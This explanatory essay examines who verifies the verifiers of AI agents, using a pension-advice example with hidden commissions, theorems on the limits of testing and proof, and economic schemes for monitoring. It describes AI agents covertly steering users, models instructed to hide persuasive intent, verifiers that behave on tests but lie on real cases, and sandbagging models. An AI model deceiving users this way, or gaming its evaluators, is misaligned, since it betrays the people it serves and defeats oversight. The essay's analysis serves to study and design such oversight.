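# Who checks the checkers of AI agents: ways of ending the regress of trust

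## The problem of who checks the checker

The regress of verifiers is a problem of delegated trust. A person who cannot judge how well someone is serving them may ask a second party to check, but then has to decide whether to believe the second party. If they ask a third party to check the second, they face the same decision again. People have long had this problem with guards, judges and accountants. They now have it with AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks for someone, such as shopping, booking or moving money, with little supervision.

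The user is the person an agent acts for, and the supplier is the company that builds or runs the agent. Their interests can differ. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) gives the legal definition of loyalty: someone who holds power on another's behalf must act in that person's interests and not put their own or a third party's first. By this standard, an agent is loyal if it acts for the user when the user's interests conflict with the supplier's or anyone else's. When no interests conflict, a disloyal agent behaves just like a loyal one, which is partly why disloyalty is hard to see. A verifier is any person, organisation or AI system that reports to the user on whether the agent is loyal.

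The essayist Gwern (2025), in *Guardian Angels*, argues that chatbots are aligned with their owners and badly misaligned with their users, because the owners earn from advertisements and subscriptions. The legal scholar Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, argues more mildly that an agent may have no interests of its own, but that for-profit companies build the most advanced agents, and these do not by default show their users the single-minded loyalty that the law expects of a human agent. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) points out that this legal duty does not currently extend to conversational AI. Gwern proposes training an agent to copy one user's values, so that it is allied with that user by design. But a user who buys such an agent from a company still needs some reason to believe that the company built what it described.

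### A pension and a hidden commission

Suppose a woman of forty asks her agent to choose a pension fund. The agent reads her payslips and tax returns, compares several hundred funds and recommends one. The fund charges half a percentage point a year more than a plain index fund, which holds the whole market, but it offers a manager who picks the investments and a partial guarantee against losses. For some people those are worth paying for. If they are not worth it for her, the extra charge slowly adds up to a large loss. With equal returns before charges, a sum left in the more expensive fund for thirty years ends up about 14% smaller. She does not know whether the agent's supplier earns a commission on every sale of that fund.

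*Robo-Advisors Beyond Automation* (2025) notes that commissions and sales targets often weaken a human adviser's duty to the client, and that the way an AI adviser earns revenue can bring the same conflict back. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler case, in which a sponsored product costs more than its rival but is otherwise equal. The pension case is harder because the two funds are not equal, so an adviser can give respectable reasons for a disloyal recommendation.

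The agent need not lie, either. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) happens to use retirement planning as an example: an answer may subtly favour active management over index funds, with no product named and no sentence that anyone could label "Sponsored". The steering can start even earlier, in the questions. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes a shopping assistant that asks about the attribute on which the sponsored product does well and leaves out another that the buyer cares about more. Our pension agent might ask how she would feel about losing a fifth of her savings in a year, and never ask how she feels about charges. Her answer would be truthful, and a recommendation that followed from it faithfully could still be the wrong one. (In that paper's synthetic tests a mild commercial instruction had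 no effect. An explicit instruction to steer through questions alone did.)

### Why the regress is usually harmless

Most people who hire a plumber on a friend's advice never ask who vouches for the friend. They don't need to, because they can tell the next morning whether the radiator is warm. They can judge the result without understanding plumbing, and they can use it to judge the friend too. If he recommends three bad plumbers in a row, they stop trusting his recommendations. The chain of trust ends at a result the customer can see, however many people vouched for one another.

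A pension offers her very little of this. The result arrives in thirty years, and a disappointing one might be the fault of the market. In Kolt's example of an investment adviser, neither the client nor anyone else may be able to tell whether a decision is sound when the adviser makes it. He also cites an observation from the economics of delegation that people hire agents for skills they lack, and so can't check the work themselves.

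*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) offers some evidence on how well users notice steering for themselves. In the study, 2,012 frequent readers of e-books each chose one book to receive from a catalogue in which the researchers had secretly marked a random fifth as sponsored. When a search page ranked the sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of readers picked one, roughly what chance would give. When an AI model was instructed to persuade them to pick one, 61.2% did. When the model was also told to hide its intent, 40.7% did, and only 14.6% of readers in that group reported noticing any bias. Steering ought to be easier to notice when people are choosing by their own taste, as they were here. However, only one e-book was at stake, and the researchers had instructed the models to steer, so the result is evidence about what users miss,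 not about what suppliers do.

Users can already protect themselves to some extent, though. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that a user request of about twenty words (thirty tokens) removed the tendency to favour sponsored recommendations in all twelve models tested. Harmful sponsored products were an exception and still need attention. A table of charges would show our user the extra half point, but not whether the guarantee is worth that much to someone in her position, which is the judgement she wanted the agent for.

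Suppose she asks a second AI system, from another company, to verify the agent's work, and it returns a pass with three pages of reasons. If the second system is also better at this than she is, she still can't tell a good reason from a well-made bad one. Kolt points out that AI monitors in general are susceptible to the same risks as the agents they watch, and that their failures do more damage once people rely on them. The problem predates AI, since a human pension adviser also knows more than most clients. But with AI, users may lose the option of asking a human expert, which works only while experts can follow the agent's work. If the agents and the AI verifiers surpass the experts too, no human will be able to judge the recommendation directly.

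### Endless, circular or stopped

The classic statement of the problem comes from Juvenal's sixth *Satire*, where friends advise a husband to lock up his wife and have her watched, and the speaker asks who will guard the guards themselves. Plato had given the opposite view some five centuries earlier. In the *Republic*, Socrates says that the guardians of the city must not get drunk, and Glaucon agrees that it would be absurd for a guardian to need a guard. In his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, the economist Hurwicz (2007) presents Juvenal as the pessimist about oversight and Plato as the optimist. He ends up closer to the optimist, for reasons involving incentives and elections.

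A chain of verifiers can take only three shapes. It can end with a verifier that nobody vouches for, loop back to a verifier that has already appeared, or go on forever, with a new verifier vouching for each previous one.

Nobody can build an endless chain of checkers. Hurwicz remarks drily that an infinity of guardians "is not usually available". Even if it were, it might not help. According to *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026), an infinite tower of AI overseers never reaches a certified base, just as a finite one always has an uncertified top.

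A circle needs only a few guards. In Hurwicz's version, one guard watches the treasure, a second watches the first, a third watches the second, and the first also watches the third. He says this works provided that watching makes the guards behave truthfully. But a user who sees only three reports, in which each guard vouches for another, would see the same thing if all three were splitting the treasure. She needs some outside reason to think that the consistency of the reports means the guards are honest.

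The remaining option is to stop, which people do all the time. Gwern tells of a great-aunt who had stopped answering her phone because of scams and screened everything through her daughter, and nobody in the story asks who checks the daughter. But *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) points out that a regress of evaluators can be finite and still lack grounding. The point where a user stops asking for a further verifier is only as good as the reason for stopping there.

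### What a pass is worth

Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of agents are disloyal, and that the verifier catches 80% of the disloyal ones and wrongly flags 5% of the loyal ones. Out of 1,000 users, 100 have a disloyal agent, and the verifier passes 20 of those agents. The other 900 have a loyal agent, and the verifier passes 855. Of the 875 agents that pass, 20 are disloyal. The verifier is therefore useful to a user whose agent passes, because her chance of having a disloyal agent drops from 10% to 2.3%.

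The supplier may also have bought the verifier, in which case the verifier passes the agent whatever it finds. If the chance of this is 20%, the verifier is honest for 800 of the users, and it passes 16 disloyal agents and 684 loyal ones. For the other 200 it passes every agent, 20 disloyal and 180 loyal. That makes 900 passes, of which 36, or 4%, go to disloyal agents. A pass is still worth having, but more than half of the disloyal agents that get one were passed by a bought verifier.

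The user can estimate the 80% and the 5% by testing the verifier on cases whose answers she already knows, or by relying on someone who has done so. This works much less well for the 20%, because a bought verifier has every reason to behave on a case that might be a test. The verifier's own assurance is not evidence that it is honest. Past scandals show only how many bought verifiers were caught, not how many there were. The natural next step is to have a second verifier investigate the first.

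Suppose she does. The second verifier catches 80% of bought verifiers and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones, and there is a 20% chance that the supplier has bought it too. If the second verifier passes the first, the chance that the first is bought drops from 20% to 8.6%, and the chance that the agent is disloyal drops from 4% to 3%. She can keep adding verifiers in this way. The table shows how these chances change if every verifier has the same error rates and the supplier buys each one independently of the others.

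| Chance that the supplier has bought any one verifier | Disloyal agent after a pass from one verifier | From a chain of two | From a chain of three | From an endless chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 20% | 4.0% | 3.0% | 2.9% | 2.8% |
| 50% | 6.4% | 5.5% | 5.2% | 5.0% |

The second verifier helps a little, and further ones add almost nothing. The assumption in the left-hand column matters far more than the length of the chain. She is worse off with an endless chain if the true figure is 50% than with a single verifier if it is 20%. However many verifiers she adds, she still has to make that assumption about the one at the top, which nobody checks.

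The figures also overstate the verifier's reliability because they assume that verifiers are bought at random. A supplier with a commission to hide has more reason to buy a verifier than one without. If 20% of verifiers are still bought, but those 200 include all 100 who check a disloyal agent, then 960 agents pass, including all 100 disloyal ones. An agent that passes then has a 10.4% chance of being disloyal, slightly higher than if she had never asked the verifier.

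### Incompetent and disloyal verifiers

A verifier can fail the user through incompetence, by missing the commission because the agent hid it well, or through disloyalty, by seeing the commission and passing the agent anyway. Glaucon's and Juvenal's guards happen to differ in the same way. The drunken guardian whom Socrates worries about does "not know where on earth he is", whereas the guards in one manuscript of Juvenal know about the wife's affairs and take payment from her for keeping quiet.

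The user cannot tell from a single report whether her verifier is honest or for sale. An honest verifier that catches 64% of disloyal agents and wrongly flags 4% of loyal ones passes 900 agents, 36 of them disloyal, and so does the better verifier that the supplier buys one time in five. Honest mistakes occur mostly in difficult cases, whereas a bought verifier's occur where the most money is at stake. A more capable verifier would make fewer honest mistakes, but if the supplier had bought it, it would use the extra capability to write a more convincing report. Penalties for false reports might deter a verifier that is for sale, but would do little to improve one that is already trying its best.

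Kolt draws the same distinction for the agents themselves, arguing that the usual legal and economic tools address motivation, while the harm from AI agents often comes from a lack of competence. Most errors by AI verifiers may likewise be plain mistakes. Still, an AI verifier can be disloyal without having motives of its own, if the company that runs it takes the supplier's money and adjusts it to favor the supplier. A supplier that chooses the verifier can also exploit incompetence without bribing anyone, by picking one that is bad at spotting commissions.

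### Four places to stop

Since the chain has to stop somewhere, the choice is about where, and on what grounds. There are four main candidates:

- The user can rely on an anchor, a verifier such as a public institution that she trusts without asking another verifier to vouch for it.
- She can ask many verifiers whose errors and incentives are independent, so that one verifier's mistake on a case does not make another's more likely and no single party can gain from, or pay for, the same false report from several of them.
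- She can rely on competition between verifiers who gain by exposing each other's false reports.
- She can accept residual trust, the reliance that remains after she has made every check available to her.

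## Formal limits on certifying a more capable verifier

The user would need none of these stopping points if she could certify a verifier herself, either by testing it thoroughly or by getting a proof that it works. Two 2026 preprints, neither peer-reviewed, argue that she can't: Ahmed Mahran's *What Lies Beyond Perception*, which covers tests, and Jose Pascual Gumbau Mezquita's *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, which covers proofs. The argument about tests applies to her situation much better than the argument about proofs.

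### What a test can show

Mahran describes an evaluator by which cases it can tell apart. Take four situations the user might be in after her agent has recommended a pension fund:

| Case | Recommended fund | Is a guarantee worth paying for in her position? | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | Cheap, no guarantee | No | Sound |
| b | Cheap, no guarantee | Yes | Unsound |
| c | Expensive, with guarantee | Yes | Sound |
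| d | Expensive, with guarantee | No | Unsound |

She can tell a and b from c and d by reading the charge, but she can't tell a from b, or c from d, because that takes a judgement about her whole financial position. In Mahran's terms, her partition has two cells, {a, b} and {c, d}. His one axiom is that what an evaluator does with a case depends only on how the case looks to it, so she must give a and b the same verdict.

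This also limits the tests she can set. A test consists of cases, each with its acceptable replies, and she can grade it only if cases that look alike to her have the same acceptable replies. A verifier that can tell apart everything she can, and perhaps more, can always work out which of her two cells a case belongs to and give a reply she accepts for that cell. It can therefore pass every test she can grade, as long as each case has an acceptable reply. But a verifier that confuses b with c must give both the same reply, so if no reply is acceptable for both, it will get one of them wrong.

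So a pass can show that the verifier sees at least as much as she does, but never how much more it sees. It sets a floor and no ceiling. The most informative test available to her is what Mahran calls the echo test, in which she sends a case and accepts any reply that she can't distinguish from what she sent. He proves that no other test she can grade reveals more about what the verifier can tell apart. (It reveals nothing about competence. A photocopier would pass.)

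The missing ceiling matters because she would like to establish, among other things, that the verifier cannot tell test cases from real ones. A bought verifier can behave on test cases and lie on real ones only if it can tell them apart. If it notices differences that she doesn't, no amount of testing will show her that it can't tell them apart. Mahran also proves a stronger result, that a system that can distinguish everything a weaker system can is able to copy the weaker one's behaviour exactly. Nobody who only watches its replies can then detect the difference, however perceptive they are. Treating failure on the echo test as a sign of concealment wouldn't help her either. If she tried every case, she would flag each honest verifier that confuses two cases she can tell apart, and miss a more capable one posing as her equal.

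These results are about what a verifier could do. To fool her in practice, it would also have to know how the cases look to her, and the theorems don't show that any real system knows this. The floor is certain only if she tries every case, and a weak verifier can also pass by guessing. On the echo test, a verifier that confuses two cases has up to a one in four chance of passing on both, although giving it each case five times cuts this to at most one in 1,024.

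A tester who can do more than read a model's replies is in a better position. In an experiment Mahran discusses, Tice and colleagues (2025) added random noise to the weights of language models they had told to underperform. Scores rose in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark, probably because the noise disrupted the underperformance before it damaged the ability. A pension customer can't do this to a company's model, but an auditor with access to the weights could.

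### Two verifiers who see more than the user

Suppose she hires two verifiers. An index-fund specialist can tell a from b but cannot tell guaranteed funds apart. A guarantee specialist can tell c from d but not a from b. Both can read charges. Together they can tell all four cases apart, which neither can do alone. Mahran's general rule is that a new verifier lets a panel tell more cases apart only if it can distinguish two cases that the panel could not.

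The index-fund specialist now reports that her case is *a*. She sees a cheap fund, which is also what she would see if the case were *b*. If she sent it a batch of cases that look alike to her and it gave different answers, she would learn that it was drawing some distinction. She would not learn whether its answers were correct, because a specialist that confused *a* with *b* would divide the cases in the same way. By sending the same file several times, she could catch a specialist that answered at random, but not one that answered according to whether the file's length was odd or even.

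To get further, she needs either old cases whose outcomes she can now see or answers from an expert, whom she then has to trust.

Mahran also works out that a dishonest source can get away with lying about exactly those distinctions that no other source draws, assuming that the other sources stay truthful and the evaluator compares them. If the supplier buys the index-fund specialist, that specialist can pass off b as a, since neither the user nor the guarantee specialist can see the difference. It can't pass off d as a, because the user can read the charge.

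This has a consequence for choosing a panel. A third verifier that could also tell a from b would add nothing to what the panel can tell apart, but it would take away the index-fund specialist's room to lie, unless the supplier had bought it too. She would see two conflicting reports, though not which of them was false. To cover more cases she wants verifiers with different skills, while to catch dishonest ones she wants their skills to overlap. (Overlapping skills are less useful if they come with overlapping mistakes, which researchers have measured in AI verifiers.)

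The four cases also show why a finite chain of verifiers can still lack grounding. From her two cells, the chain can go up at most two steps, first to a verifier with three cells, like either of the specialists, and then to one with four, which tells every case apart and so ends the chain. But certifying that the top verifier is right about a and b requires telling a from b, and she can't. Mahran argues that the same holds for any finite set of cases, because nobody below the top can confirm that a given verifier has reached it.

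She may still have good reasons to believe the specialist, such as what it stands to lose by lying, but testing it on questions whose answers she can't tell apart won't give her any.

### Is the regress an undecidability result?

Gumbau Mezquita claims more than this. His starting point is Rice's theorem of 1953, by which no single procedure can take any program whatever and always decide correctly whether its behaviour has a given property. (The exceptions are trivial properties, which either every program has or none does.)

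No procedure can decide, for every program, whether it gives loyal pension advice. To prove this, suppose one could. Take any program X and write an agent that runs X and gives loyal advice once X finishes. If X never finishes, the agent never gives any advice. We could therefore use the procedure on this agent to decide whether X finishes. But Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide this for all programs. Questions that no procedure can settle in every instance are called undecidable.

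Gumbau Mezquita then lets the program modify itself. Under certain conditions, whether the program keeps its safety status through its next modification is also a property of its behaviour, so Rice's theorem applies again. He also adds a second AI system to supervise the first, and argues that a supervisor can follow everything a general system might do only if it is equally general. The theorem would then apply to the supervisor, to the supervisor's supervisor, and so on. On this view, asking who verifies the verifier leads to the same undecidability result at every level.

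He presents this as the formal counterpart of an informal regress in Roman Yampolskiy's *What are the ultimate limits to computational techniques* (2017), first posted as the preprint *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016). But Yampolskiy's regress has a different cause. Anyone who checks a proof might make a mistake, so someone else has to check their work, until no checkers are left. Yampolskiy treats Rice's theorem as one of several separate obstacles to verification.

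Yampolskiy concludes that certainty is out of reach, but that we can raise our confidence as far as we like short of that by putting more resources into checking. This is right when several checkers examine the same proof and their errors are independent. If each of three checkers misses a flaw 20% of the time, all three miss it 0.8% of the time. But the conclusion fails for a chain in which each checker verifies only the one before it, because the first checker's own mistakes remain. This is why the risk in the earlier table levelled off after two or three verifiers.

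Undecidability is not a matter of degree, but it rules out less than Gumbau Mezquita's conclusion suggests. Rice's theorem shows that no single procedure works for all programs, but a proof can still be possible for one program, or for a class of programs designed to be provable. A program that looks up charges in a table and recommends the cheapest fund is easy to prove correct. Engineers can also build larger programs out of parts they have already proved correct, and refuse to run anything else. The user has one agent and one verifier, so she doesn't need a procedure for all programs.

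Gumbau Mezquita accepts that anyone could in principle settle a question about one fixed, finite system by checking every possibility. A language model with fixed weights and limits on the length of its prompts and replies is such a system. But the search would be too large to carry out. With 50,000 possible tokens (the word fragments that these models read), there are about 10^470 different prompts of a hundred tokens, and he points out that in the worst case no shortcut is likely to exist. A clever proof can still sometimes avoid a huge search, so this limit is less strict than Rice's theorem, which rules out certain procedures altogether.

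His answer is that a general AI won't stay fixed, so a proof about the current version may not apply to later ones. He gives much the same answer to Melo and colleagues, who argued in *Scientific Reports* in 2025 that restricting AI to machines guaranteed to halt makes alignment decidable. His theorem about towers of supervisors assumes that every supervisor can rewrite itself, and that its way of rewriting programs would turn at least one safe program into an unsafe one. A company could instead freeze each version of its verifier and check the next one before releasing it. Or it could allow only a few kinds of change, all of which preserve the property in question, in which case, as he says himself, the theorem does not apply. The verifier would be slower or less adaptable, but that seems acceptable for checking pension advice.

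### Ending the chain in a small proof checker

A supervisor may not need to be as general as the system it supervises, because a chain of verifiers can go down in ability as well as up. A formal proof is a list of lines, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of a few fixed rules. Finding a proof may take great ability, but a program can check it by confirming each line in turn. Such a program can be short enough for people to inspect line by line.

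It then makes no difference whether the agent, a bought verifier or the supplier wrote the proof, because a false step would fail the check. The proof can be enormous as long as the checker is small. Yampolskiy mentions a proof of 200 terabytes, which no person could read. Similarly, some debate procedures require the judge to settle only one small step of a dispute.

Gumbau Mezquita lists a version of this among his methods of containment. The AI system must attach a proof of safety before it acts, and a fast, simple program checks the proof. He notes that this prevents the system from taking safe actions whose proofs are too complex.

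Somebody still has to trust the checker and the computer it runs on. Yampolskiy quotes Donald MacKenzie, a historian of mechanized proof, who asks whether the proving software would need formal verification too and repeats Juvenal's question about who guards the guards. But the question is now much easier, because people can judge whether a short program follows a few fixed rules. People with no connection to one another can read the same program or write their own and compare the results. A user who can't read code has to rely on them, which amounts to asking many independent verifiers, but now about something within human ability.

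A checker establishes that a stated conclusion follows from stated assumptions, but it can't establish that the conclusion was the one people wanted. Smith wrote in 1985, in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, that a program "proven correct" may still not do what you intend.

Kadaboina (2026), in *Pramāṇa*, another preprint without peer review, describes how far mechanical checks might go for the claims of AI agents. The proposal responds to a regress that Kadaboina met while testing AI models as reviewers of computer code. One panel of three models flagged as faulty 2 of 40 supposedly correct programs from one collection and 25 of 60 from another. In the second collection, some of the flagged programs did have faults, which the tests supplied with the collection had missed. Measuring the reviewers therefore required better answers than the tests gave, and a stronger AI reviewer would have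 raised the same question again. (The study was exploratory, and a single person decided which of the flagged programs were really faulty.)

Kadaboina's remedy is to remove the AI judge wherever possible. The agent attaches to each claim a record that anyone can check mechanically against its source. In the pension case, a simple program could confirm that the stated charge matches the fund's published figure and that a quoted sentence appears in the policy. If the agent had applied an explicit rule, a program could rerun that too. However, the sources have to be accurate, and a supplier could publish a false figure at an address it controls. Kadaboina also says that the check covers only the record of a decision, not whether the decision was right. A program would have no source for checking the claim that a guarantee is worth half a percentage point a year to this particular woman.

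To prove that her agent is loyal, someone would first have to define loyalty formally, and there is no agreed way to do this. The legal definition depends on the user's interests, so a formal version would have to specify them, including how much she would pay to avoid a loss, which she may not know herself. It would also need a model of the world she will retire into. Seshia and colleagues, whom Yampolskiy quotes, warn that for AI systems it may be impossible even to list the features of the environment that a model should include.

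Parts of loyalty are easier to state. For instance, one could try to prove that the agent would recommend the same fund whatever commission the supplier earned on it. Such a proof would be useful, and it is straightforward for a program that never receives information about commissions. But the supplier could have trained the agent to prefer funds with a manager, knowing that those funds pay commissions. The proof would still be correct, because the commission never enters the calculation, but she would end up in the expensive fund anyway.

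A further condition could rule out an unjustified preference for managed funds, if someone could formally define "unjustified". Each added condition closes a gap but makes the statement longer and harder to judge, until she needs someone to tell her whether it amounts to loyalty. People may be better at answering that question than at checking the proof. In another passage that Yampolskiy quotes, the mathematician William Thurston observed that people are usually not very good at checking a proof's formal correctness, but quite good at noticing its possible weaknesses.

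## Economic models of guarding the guardians

The user can't establish by tests or proofs that her verifier is honest, but she may be able to make honesty more profitable than dishonesty. Economists have looked for ways to do this since the 1970s, usually assuming that the guards are humans who care only about money. Their reasoning also applies to an AI verifier if the company that runs it responds to money, because the company decides how carefully the verifier checks and what it reports. Every such arrangement still requires the user to observe something herself, which is usually difficult in the pension case.

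### Devices, honest officials and voters

In his Nobel lecture, Hurwicz lists several ways in which societies enforce rules without an endless line of guards. The simplest is a physical device. Some car parks have spikes that slash the tyres of anyone who leaves by the wrong exit, and the spikes cannot be bribed. For the pension user, a comparable device might be a limit at her bank on how much money the agent can move. She would need to see that the limit is in place and trust whoever set it. But devices only deal with offences that a mechanism can recognise. Spikes only have to respond to a car's direction, and no equally simple mechanism can judge whether a guarantee is worth half a percentage point a year to her. Hurwicz calls devices "perhaps least important".

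He puts more weight on "intervenors", people whose ethical standards rule out corruption and who have enough power, money or standing to discourage it in others. He thinks such people exist but are rare, and that well-functioning societies try to choose their judges and rulers from among them. An intervenor at the top of a chain of guardians needs no guard, which is what Glaucon assumed about all the guardians.

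The user can't easily tell whether an intervenor is honest. An official who would never take a bribe has the same record as one who would take a large enough bribe but has never been offered it. She learns something only from occasions when an official lost something by being honest, such as when a regulator's ruling later kept him from getting a well-paid job, and most officials have few of those. An intervenor also has to be competent, since an honest regulator who can't follow the agent's reasoning will unknowingly pass disloyal agents.

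*Can Society Function Without Ethical Agents?* (Strulovici, 2020) considers investigators who have no ethical motives, look into a matter one after another and can easily manipulate what they find. Whether society can function with only such people depends on what Strulovici calls information attrition, a condition on how much evidence is available. Reproducible scientific evidence is the favourable case, since a later investigator can always run the experiment again. AI agents could offer a similar advantage. If a supplier had to keep a frozen copy of the agent that advised a customer, any number of investigators could put the same questions to it years later, which is impossible with a human adviser's conversation. They would still need some assurance that it was the same agent.

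Hurwicz relies on voters in a society without intervenors. Suppose the guards and their supervisors are corrupt. If the supervisors hold elected office, citizens can vote them out, which gives the next supervisors a reason to make the guards do their job. The chain then ends with the voters, who need no further guard because they are protecting themselves. A public pensions office that tested AI agents could be an anchor of this kind. The user would trust it without judging its tests, because voters could punish the politicians in charge if it failed.

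But voters can only punish failures they notice. If the office passes disloyal agents, seven elections, held every four years, go by before the damage shows. Voters would do better with figures that appear sooner. For instance, the office could publish the average charge each agent's users pay. A voter could then see that one agent's users pay half a point more than another's, but not whether they get anything worthwhile for the extra charge.

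Economists who study regulation don't assume that a public office is loyal either. *The Politics of Government Decision Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) models a regulator that may come to identify with the industry, but advocacy groups have a chance to change its proposed rules at a public hearing. How well this works depends partly on how effective the groups are. Consumer groups with their own specialists could likewise contest the pensions office's verdicts. The office would then deserve more trust, but people would partly be trusting the consumer groups, which need money and access to the agents.

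### Guards in a circle and officials with ambitions

Hurwicz assumes that watching makes the three guards in his circle truthful, but that is most of what the circle was supposed to achieve. Suppose instead that watching only lets one guard see what another does. If the first guard steals from the treasure and the second sees it, the second will report the theft only if he expects to gain by it. He has reason to worry, because the third guard watches him and the first watches the third. The first can therefore threaten to denounce the third unless the third denounces the second.

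Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, objects that guards in a circle indirectly control their own guards and can easily collude. The circle may well keep three honest guards honest, but nothing about it would make three thieves stop stealing. Hurwicz suggests that one intervenor among them might be enough, but the user would then have to know that there is one, or else count the treasure herself from time to time.

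Fear of retaliation can keep a guard quiet even when guards don't check each other in a circle. Chassang and Padró i Miquel study anti-corruption schemes in which the wrongdoer can credibly threaten to retaliate against likely whistleblowers. An AI supplier can make such a threat because it can cut off a verifier's access to its agent after a critical report.

In Hurwicz's last example, the members of a public agency took bribes and gave a percentage to their supervisors, who passed a percentage on to theirs. Senior judicial officials then set up a sting that led to arrests. Nobody had elected these officials, and Hurwicz does not assume that they were especially virtuous. Self-interest was enough to motivate them, because the sting helped their careers and protected them from blame.

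This requires someone near the top to gain more from exposing the corruption than from joining it. It also requires the people who hand out promotions to be able to tell a real scandal from an invented one, because otherwise an ambitious official could build a career on false accusations. Arrests based on a sting meet this second condition fairly well. In the pension case, a bank record of a hidden commission would also meet it, but a verifier's opinion that the guarantee was a bad choice for this woman would not.

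### Giving the verifier a share of what is left

In 1972 the economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz asked who would monitor the monitor in a firm. If two people do a job together and split the proceeds, each bears the full burden of his own effort but gets only half of what it produces, so both work too little. The firm can have a monitor watch them. Alchian and Demsetz proposed that the monitor keep whatever is left after wages. He then loses money if he lets the workers idle, so nobody needs to check that he is watching.

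In *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (working paper 2010, journal article 2012), Rahman points out a flaw in basing workers' pay on a monitor's report. The monitor can wait until the workers have done the work, report that they were idle, and keep their wages.

The user could apply the idea by promising her verifier a share of her final pension. The scheme requires her to observe only the size of her pension, which she can do without judging any advice. Suppose she has $100,000 that would grow to $400,000 in the cheap fund. The expensive fund would leave her with 14% less, or $344,000, so if the guarantee is useless to her, a disloyal recommendation costs her $56,000. A verifier with a 1% share would lose $560 by letting the recommendation pass, so the supplier could bribe it with $600. If the supplier stands to earn $10,000 from the sale, it could offer up to that much, and the verifier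 would need a share of about 18% to refuse. But 18% of $400,000 is over $70,000, more than the disloyal recommendation would have cost her.

(The verifier would also have to wait thirty years for its share, which makes it cheaper to bribe today. And a share of the final sum gives it no reason to care how much risk she can bear, so it might reject a guarantee that she needs.)

### A bank that depositors need not check

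Depositors can't check the businesses their bank lends to or verify that the banker has checked them. *Financial Intermediation and Delegated Monitoring* (Diamond, 1984) explained how a bank can serve depositors anyway, and *Financial Intermediation as Delegated Monitoring* (Diamond, 1996) gives a small example.

A business needs $1 million, which 10,000 people could lend at $100 each. Its project will be worth $1.4 million with a probability of 80% and $1 million otherwise, but only the owner will know which. Checking costs each lender $200, twice what they lent. If they don't check, they can only threaten to close the business whenever it pays less than it promised. In the 20% of cases where the project is worth only $1 million, they close the business and get nothing. To earn 5% on average, they have to charge 31.25% interest.

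A bank could do the checking once for all the depositors, but then the banker could keep some of the money and blame the business. So the depositors make the same threat to him, that they will close the bank unless he pays them a fixed sum. With a single loan this achieves nothing, because the bank runs short exactly when the business does. With two independent loans, a good one can cover for a bad one, and the bank fails only when both go badly. With very many loans, good and bad results nearly average out, and a banker who has done the checking can almost always pay.

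| Arrangement | Chance of closure | Interest the business pays |
|---|---|---|
| Direct loans, nobody checks | 20% | 31.25% |
| Bank with two independent loans | 4% | 18.9% |
| Bank with very many independent loans | Almost 0% | 6.3% |

The banker does the checking because he makes a profit if he can pay the depositors and loses it if he can't. The depositors only have to observe whether their money arrives. In the two-loan bank, it takes an expected profit of $122,000 to motivate $400 worth of checking. This premium shrinks towards zero as the number of loans grows, so keeping a monitor honest costs almost nothing per client if it has very many independent clients.

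A pension verifier could have a million clients, but the bank's scheme would suit it badly. The bank owes each depositor a fixed sum, so nobody has to judge how much is due. A verifier that promised to compensate users with disloyal agents would need someone to decide which agents were disloyal. It could instead promise every user a minimum pension. Each user could check for herself whether the promise was kept, but only in thirty years, and the verifier would in effect be selling her another guarantee.

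The clients wouldn't be independent either. Diamond notes that even ordinary borrowers tend to get into trouble together. If a supplier hides a commission in an agent with a million users, the commission affects all of them at once, so the verifier is like a bank with one enormous loan. A verifier that covers many unrelated agents from different suppliers would be more like Diamond's bank, although a market crash would still hit all of its clients together.

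### Planted tests

Rahman proposes a solution that doesn't require anyone to wait for a final result. In his example, Ann owns a restaurant and employs Bob to count the till each night and report whether it matches the bills. If she pays him more for one report than the other, he will give the better-paid report without counting. If she pays him the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to lie, but no reason to count either.

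Rahman suggests that Ann should sometimes secretly take money out of the till. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he doesn't. Bob has to count the money to find out which report will get him paid. Rahman gives many examples of this practice. Airport authorities add images of bombs to screeners' X-ray displays, and police departments have dropped wallets of marked money near patrol officers to see whether they hand them in with all the money. Regulators who re-check a random sample of company audits use a related idea, as do researchers who plant faults in AI models for auditors to find.

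Suppose inspecting an agent costs the verifier 1, and 5% of the agents it sees are plants, which someone has secretly made disloyal. Assume for now that all other agents are loyal and that inspection never errs. The user pays the verifier a reward for each plant it flags and fines it for each flagged agent that is not a plant.

Out of 100 agents, 5 are plants. A verifier that inspects them all spends 100 and collects 5 rewards. One that passes everything without looking spends nothing and earns nothing. For inspection to be at least as good, 5 rewards must be worth at least 100, so each must be at least 20. A verifier that flags everything without looking also collects the 5 rewards, but it pays 95 fines instead of spending 100 on inspection. So 95 fines must come to at least 100, which makes each fine at least about 1.05. If the reward and the fine are slightly above these minimums, honest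 inspection beats both silence and constant alarm. It also beats flagging some agents at random, which earns an average of the two. (Rahman's own contract pays about 1.05 for each correct pass instead of fining false alarms, which comes to the same thing.)

If only 1% of agents are plants, the reward has to rise to 100. She pays the same total in rewards, so using fewer plants saves her the work of making them but requires a larger reward for each. At some point she can't afford the reward, or the verifier doesn't believe she will pay it.

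The scheme still works when its assumptions are relaxed. A verifier like the one in the earlier examples, which catches 80% of disloyal agents and wrongly flags 5% of loyal ones, needs a reward of about 26.7 and a fine of about 1.40. If inspection never errs but 10% of the other agents are disloyal, a reward of 22.2 and a fine of 1.17 are enough. In that case the user can't tell a true alarm about those agents from a false one, so she fines the verifier for both. A disloyal agent that the verifier finds has about a one in three chance of being a plant, but the reward is so much larger than the fine that reporting is well worth the risk.

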